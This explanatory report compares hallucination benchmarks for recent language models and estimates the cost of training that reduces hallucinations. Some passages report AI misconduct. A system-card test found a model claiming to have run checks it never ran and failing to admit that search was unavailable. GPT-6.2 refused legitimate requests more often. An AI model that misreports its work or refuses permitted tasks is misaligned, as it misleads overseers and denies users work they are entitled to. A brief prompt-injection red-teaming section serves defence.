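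Hallucinations did not keep falling steadily over the next few releases. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for three models that reason before answering, tested on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access graded the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
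| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is much higher than the first because one response makes many claims. If a response made ten claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 8%.

The share of responses with a major error fell by a fifth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Aigazine describes GPT-5.2 as cutting hallucinations by 30% to 40%, which is about right for major errors compared with GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

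A later setback affected far more people. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, and its length-adjusted score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Shorter answers usually leave less room for mistakes, so brevity alone doesn't explain the rise in errors. The changes OpenAI made to reduce flattery seem to have made the model somewhat less accurate.

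### Testing new models on old mistakes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a different test. OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, removed identifying details and gave the conversations to Astra. Astra's responses were substantially less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain any error and significantly less likely to repeat the reported one, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning.

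OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also make a new model look better than an older one when it isn't. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's mistakes, the first model would fail nearly every time if it tends to repeat its mistakes, while the second would fail only 10% of the time. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from "prior models", not how many came from Sol. If few did, the comparison between Sol and Astra is reasonably fair.

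Two other tests in the card cover false statements about the model's own work, which a quiz about facts such as birthdays wouldn't detect. In one, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't say so. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In the other, Sol misreported its work on programming tasks about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so the ratios are more informative than the rates would be.

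OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version in ChatGPT hallucinates markedly less, and that it refused legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts. Those refusals concern safety, not missing knowledge, so they are not the kind of abstention that TruthRL rewards.

### Anthropic's honesty rates

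Anthropic publishes some results as honesty rates, where higher is better. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on two tests of hallucinations about the model's input, compared with 84.8% and 93.8% for Claude Mythos. Creative Collaboration (2026) reported these figures under a headline about honesty but described them in the text as hallucination rates of around 90%. Opus 4.7's actual hallucination rates on these tests were therefore about 10% and 8%. The article also compares the figures with OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.2, which come from entirely different prompts.

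Anthropic also tests whether a model corrects false assumptions in questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 scored 77.2%, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those of earlier model generations.

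On a set of factual questions in several languages, Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate of the models tested, 12.1%, and declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, citing uncertainty. If all its remaining answers were correct, it got about a third of the questions right. As with gpt-5-thinking-mini, much of the low error rate came from declining to answer.

### An independent test

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. The test consists of difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, which models must answer without searching the web. Artificial Analysis (2025) calculates the net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, as in TruthRL's truthfulness score. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

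The test's "hallucination rate" differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the current version of the test, defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Based on OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

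Any two of accuracy, net score and this hallucination rate are enough to work out the third. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. This means it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and its share of correct answers is 54 percentage points higher than its share of wrong ones. It therefore got (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%, of the questions right. The table shows the same calculation for four models, with rounded figures.

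| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate as defined by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test in November 2026, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. About a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer Fable 5.1, because it answers more questions correctly.

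Press reports on Carbon show how easily people confuse these measures. Artificial Analysis lists a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Declined questions were the main reason Carbon scored only 54, since it gave about 13 correct answers for every wrong one. Tom's Hardware instead takes that score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

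*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives yet another figure for the same model. Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, or used the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is about 5% for Carbon.

### Has the independent score improved?

The change is large for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the first version of the test, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5 in the spring. Astra answered at most 21% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. The 21% is an upper limit because Astra's accuracy can't have exceeded 65%, the third-highest on Artificial Analysis's list at the time, which belonged to a Claude model.

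Anthropic's models changed less predictably. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post from arrowtsx.dev, lists a hallucination rate of 36% for Opus 4.8. The next model, Opus 5, had a rate of 50% according to The Decoder, because it answered more often when uncertain. The 62% in the table comes from its August scores at the highest reasoning setting, and The Decoder's figure may be for a different setting. Opus 5 still had the second-highest net score in August, behind Claude Fable 5, because it answered more questions correctly.

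Opus 5.5 seems to have reversed part of this. It scores 48 on the current version of the test and its accuracy can't be above 66%, so at most 18% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24% for Opus 5. The two models were tested on different sets of questions, though. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. That makes a fall in errors more impressive, but the new set isn't harder for every model, since Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46.

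A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported that in August the lowest rate on the list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was far from the most accurate. Kalai and colleagues had anticipated such a result. They point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Fable 5, by contrast, had the highest accuracy and net score when it was released but ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*

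Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, so developers could train their models on those 600. There is little sign that this has distorted the results. Across 86 models in October 2026, average scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, and models that did well on one set also did well on the other.

Summaries and reports based on documents need other tests. Vectara's leaderboard checks whether a model's summary adds anything that the source doesn't support. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. This version has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges compare each piece of work with the source documents, and any work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that does well on AA-Omniscience by declining questions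 could still fail this benchmark by misquoting a contract.

### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

Web search alone can reduce errors as much as a new model does. GPT-5.2 gave incorrect information in 10.9% of its responses without browsing and 5.8% with it, a larger reduction than the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If a developer improves the search tool and the training at the same time, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed.

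The amount of reasoning a model does also affects how often it hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 hallucinated less than earlier models "especially when reasoning". Reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, but the developer or user later chooses how much it reasons about each question. A newer model may also have been trained on more text. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and doesn't allow users to turn reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If it makes fewer errors than a model with older data and less reasoning, the newer data or the extra reasoning could explain the difference without any change in how Anthropic rewarded its answers.

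Model size is another possible explanation, although the evidence for it is weak. The June blog post argues that very large models learn to always have an answer. It cites DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, and GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters and a rate of 28%. But the post also estimates that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both have one to two trillion parameters, and their rates were 86% and 36%. Models of roughly similar size can evidently differ a great deal in how often they guess, which suggests that something in their training matters but doesn't show which step is responsible.

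OpenAI says the figures its system cards give for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, and may differ from the results it published at the time. Anyone who compares hallucination rates across successive cards is comparing different tests and sometimes different versions of the same model.

Developers' descriptions of their training don't establish whether it reduced hallucinations. The GPT-6 Astra card says that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This could well reduce factual errors, but the card doesn't claim that it produced the improvement on user-reported ones, and the section on hallucinations names no training step. The card does attribute Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of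 answers during reinforcement learning, but that statement is about whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving users.

A developer could measure the effect of a reward with a controlled comparison like the one Wei and colleagues ran for TruthRL, but it would have to pay for a second training run of a large model and disclose the result.

### Adversarial training for another purpose

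OpenAI uses adversarial training on its largest models, but the purpose it gives in the Astra card is security. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions, for example in a web page that the model will read, and OpenAI trains the model to ignore them while still completing the user's task. On OpenAI's own test of such attacks, the share that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

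The card does not describe any similar training against factual errors, perhaps partly because they are harder to detect automatically. Software can often detect a successful attack because the model does something the user didn't ask for, such as sending data to a stranger, whereas an invented birthday gives no such sign. The results show that adversarial training can work at the scale of a commercial model when success is easy to check, but they are not evidence that it would reduce hallucinations.

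### Invented citations in court

Hallucinations still cause trouble in practice. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing court decisions that a language model made up. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions against lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Because Voss's figure for Gemini 4 Carbon is doubtful, this count is best treated as approximate too.

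The tracker counts failures but not the filings that people wrote with AI and got right, so an eightfold increase doesn't mean that models had become eight times as likely to invent a case. The count would also have risen eightfold if ten times as many filings had involved AI and the share with invented citations had fallen by a fifth. And because the count is a running total, it can't fall even if models improve.

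OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Geekweek puts its users at 1.2 billion in October 2026. If each person asked the same number of questions and the error rate had halved, the total number of errors would still have risen by about 20%.

Detection has probably also changed, because judges and opposing lawyers who have heard of such cases are more likely to look up an unfamiliar citation. Other invented citations never reach a court because careful lawyers remove them first. The count also combines filings drafted with old and new models, free and paid, with and without search. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of filings, find out which model, if any, was used to draft each one, and check every citation.

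## What does this training cost?

Training a small model to hallucinate less could cost a few thousand dollars or several hundred thousand, depending mostly on how the developer checks the model's claims. Sampling answers and updating the model are fairly cheap at this size, but searching for evidence on every claim is not. Developers of large models seldom disclose what they spend on reinforcement learning, let alone how much goes towards reducing hallucinations.

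### The cost of one training run

Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a model to write accurate long answers. In each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 128 questions, which makes 1,024 answers. If each answer contains 20 claims, the developer has to check 20,480 claims per step, or about 10.2 million over 500 steps.

As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. The KL penalty adds another two, because the starting model has to process the same token. If the answers average 500 tokens, the run covers 256 million tokens and takes about 20 quintillion operations. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about 14 hours. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia H200 chip, so the run would cost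 about $34.

Real training is much slower, partly because a model writes one token at a time and chips can sit idle while the longest answers finish. Even if the run took 100 times as long, it would cost only about $3,400. Reasoning models cost more to train because they write more. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally allowed up to 14,336 tokens per answer, almost 29 times the length assumed here.

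Searching can cost far more than this. Prasad and colleagues quote $35 per 1,000 requests for web search with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows what the same run would cost at that price.

| How the developer searches | Requests | Search fees |
|---|---|---|
| Once for each claim | 10,240,000 | $358,400 |
| Once for every ten claims | 1,024,000 | $35,840 |
| Once for each answer | 512,000 | $17,920 |
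| Once for each question, storing the pages | 64,000 | $2,240 |

A language model then has to compare the claims with the evidence. If one rented chip could check five claims a second, 10.2 million checks would take about 570 hours and cost roughly $1,400. That would bring the cost of the whole run to about $7,000 with stored pages, or about $363,000 with a search for each claim. These estimates use prices from early 2026 and leave out salaries, failed runs and the cost of testing the finished model.

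Training on short questions with known answers avoids the search fees. TruthRL's reward only requires a judge to compare each answer with an answer key, so a run of this size would need 512,000 comparisons. The developer still needs a reliable key and a judge that accepts correct answers worded differently from the key.

Having people check all 10.2 million claims would be impractical, because at two minutes per claim it would take about 340,000 hours, or a year's work for 170 people. RLHF needs far fewer human judgements because a reward model does most of the scoring. If each of the roughly 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT took ten minutes and contractors earned $20 an hour, a similar set of rankings would cost about $110,000.

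A discriminator adds a second model to run and train. In VARL, Damani and colleagues start the generator and discriminator as separate copies of the same model. By the rule of thumb above, the generator takes ten operations per parameter for each token. Scoring the token with the discriminator and training on it would add eight, nearly doubling the arithmetic. VARL needs somewhat less because its discriminator trains only on accepted answers. For stories, Damani and colleagues also paid for a commercial model to describe each story before the discriminator scored it.

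Larger judges cost more to run. Bou and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter judge with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. If both models use the same number of operations per parameter, judging a token takes about 19 times as much computation as generating one. Their judge read only the final answers, which reduced the cost. Adversarial training is also unstable, so a developer may have to pay for several training runs.

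### What developers have disclosed

Early RLHF took little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, the latter about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second.)

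DeepSeek has published one of the few dollar figures for training a reasoning model. Training R1 cost $294,000, according to the supplementary material to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, as reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek estimates cost $5,576,000 to train, based on 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips (Willison, *deepseek v3*). By these figures, training R1 from V3 cost about 5% as much as training V3.

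Both dollar figures cover less than the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's estimate for V3 is exactly $2 per chip-hour, which suggests it is based on an assumed rental price. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. It also reports that DeepSeek used other chips to prepare a smaller prototype of R1.

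Khatri and colleagues report that training R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. These increases concern general reasoning ability. Some of the training may also have increased or reduced hallucinations, but nobody can work out from the published figures how much compute went into that effect.

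Finding a good training recipe can cost more than using it. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to compare training methods for maths and programming. Even at the price quoted for the older H200, this would cost about $960,000, more than three times the reported cost of training R1. Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and many comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours each.

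The study did produce a way to avoid some of this expense. Khatri and colleagues found that performance on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1 and M is 10,000 hours, a model gets 50% of its possible gain after 10,000 hours, 75% after 30,000 and 90% after 90,000. Going from 75% to 90% takes twice as many hours as reaching 75%, so a developer might reasonably stop early.

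Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run and closely predicted the second half. They also found that some methods that did better with little compute did worse with more, so a developer relying on a small trial can choose the wrong method unless they also estimate where each method's curve will level off. They did not test rewards for factual accuracy or abstention, and training with those rewards may not follow the same curve.

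A larger model may need less reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarizes these experiments and reports that a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes the compute needed to pretrain the larger model and run it for users.

### Fewer searches and fewer checks

Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward for long answers, reduces both searching and checking. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched for pages once per question before training and stored them. A typical run had 2,000 steps, each with 16 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of 256,000 answers. If the run made four passes through the questions, there were about 8,000 questions, and searching once for each would have cost about $280 at the Gemini price. Searching for each of 20 claims in every answer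 would have cost about $179,000.

Judging a whole answer at once also reduces the amount of evidence the checker has to process. The claim-by-claim check used up to 1,024 tokens of evidence per claim, or up to 20,480 for an answer with 20 claims, while the whole-answer check used up to 4,096 in total. The whole-answer check processed answers two to four times as fast, with four copies of a 32-billion-parameter checker running on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training with it still cut hallucinations substantially and largely preserved the model's other skills, so the faster check did not obviously produce a worse model.

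RLAC saves money by checking only the facts its critic selects, and HARPO does so by using a reward model with only 4 billion parameters. But HARPO's reward model missed many hallucinations, and a small reward model is worth the savings only if the language model doesn't learn to make more of the errors it misses.

### Rewards from a model's internal activations

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to replace most of the external checking with signals from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, in this case to predict whether a claim is likely to be false. The approach relies on earlier evidence that a model's activations can contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in its answers.

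One method uses four probes with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The first probe finds factual claims in an answer, and the second flags the doubtful ones. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and the other two probes score its retractions and corrections. Those scores supply most of the reward. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

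For example, the model stated that the European Commission had blocked a railway merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then added that it was not aware of such a decision in that year and that the user should check. The researchers counted the response as a successful retraction, although it didn't give the correct year, 2019.

Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search to score the same 9.8 million retractions and corrections would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes, for which Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections. At the same price per request, that work would cost roughly $58,000. With it included, scoring with Gemini would cost between five and six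 times as much as using the probes for a first run. Later runs from the same starting model could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow.

Most of the headline 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on running the probes whenever the model answers a question. The table separates the effects. "Monitoring" means the probes flag claims as the model writes, and the model inserts retractions and corrections into its answer. The second and fourth figures are calculated from the detailed results.

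| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no monitoring | 10% |
| Original model with monitoring | 31% |
| SFT with monitoring | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning with monitoring, one attempt at each correction | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning with monitoring, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

Without monitoring, the trained model made about 15.8 false claims per answer, down from 17.5 before training. Its answers contained roughly 63 claims both before and after training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on general tests stayed about the same, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

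Monitoring caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model properly retracted or corrected 58% of those, with more retractions than corrections. The probes also wrongly flagged about one claim per answer. The trained model left almost none of these claims unchanged, while the original model left more than a third unchanged. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, the model denied knowing of a real court case and then kept retracting its own statements about it.

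Asking Gemma to judge its own corrections in words would be simpler than training probes, but it worked badly. When the original model made 256 attempts at each correction, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the detected errors, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the attempts itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more. Prasad and colleagues did not repeat that test with the final method because it was too expensive.

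Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the final results, so errors it makes consistently could affect both. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### Paying once or at every query

A developer pays for training once per model, but pays for web search or repeated sampling every time someone asks a question. If the two approaches work equally well, training becomes cheaper after this many queries:

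break-even point = cost of training ÷ extra cost per query of the alternative

At $35 per 1,000 requests, one search adds 3.5 cents to a query. Repeated sampling adds 0.9 cents if each answer costs 0.1 cents to generate and the software compares ten answers instead of producing one. The table uses the two estimates for the 500-step run.

| Cost of training | Break-even with one search per query | Break-even with ten samples per query |
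|---|---|---|
| $7,000, with stored pages | 200,000 queries | 780,000 queries |
| $363,000, with a search for each claim | 10.4 million queries | 40 million queries |

A company whose internal tool answers 1,000 questions a day would take 200 days to recover a $7,000 training cost through saved search fees, and 28 years to recover $363,000. A public service that answers a million questions a day would recover $7,000 in about five hours and $363,000 in about ten days. The company may also switch to a newer base model before it breaks even, and would then have to train again.

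The two approaches rarely work equally well. Search can supply a birthday that the model never learned, while training may only teach it to say "I don't know", sometimes leaving it with fewer correct answers. Repeated sampling is a closer substitute for abstention training. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a filter based on several sampled answers was about as good as TruthRL at choosing which questions to decline. If a trained model still needs search for recent events, the developer pays for both and saves nothing on those queries.

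Training can also change how much compute each answer takes. Binary RAR more than halved the number of claims in biographies, so they should take less compute to generate. RLCR makes answers longer because the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. With Features as Rewards, the probes flag about six claims per answer, and the model writes about 180 tokens for each retraction or correction. One attempt per flagged claim adds roughly 1,100 tokens to an answer, but 32 attempts add about 36,000, for an improvement of only about one percentage point.

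### What a small developer would need

Training on short questions is the most accessible option. TruthRL and the methods that train a model to state its confidence need an open model, a few chips and several thousand questions with reliable answers. Public question sets can cover general knowledge, but a small hospital or law firm may have to pay experts to write an answer key for its own subject.

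The developer also needs someone who can recognise a faulty reward, such as the rule-based check that made a model trained with TruthRL abstain on almost every question. Software won't report this as a failure, since the reward may still be rising. Finding the cause could take several more runs, which is a bigger problem for a developer who can afford only two or three.

Claim checking requires more hardware. Binary RAR's checker alone used eight H100s, which would cost about $460 a day at the price quoted for an H200. Adversarial methods also need good reference answers. Damani and colleagues had 22,000 bug fixes and 25,000 stories written by people to train on. Few small developers have a comparable collection of expert answers in their own field.

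Features as Rewards is the hardest to reproduce, even though its rewards cost little to compute. Prasad and colleagues used 128 H200 GPUs, millions of labelled claims and specialist knowledge of how to train probes. A developer who can use a model only through a company's online service usually can't read its activations or change its training, and would have to rely on search, repeated sampling or whatever abstention the company has already trained into the model.
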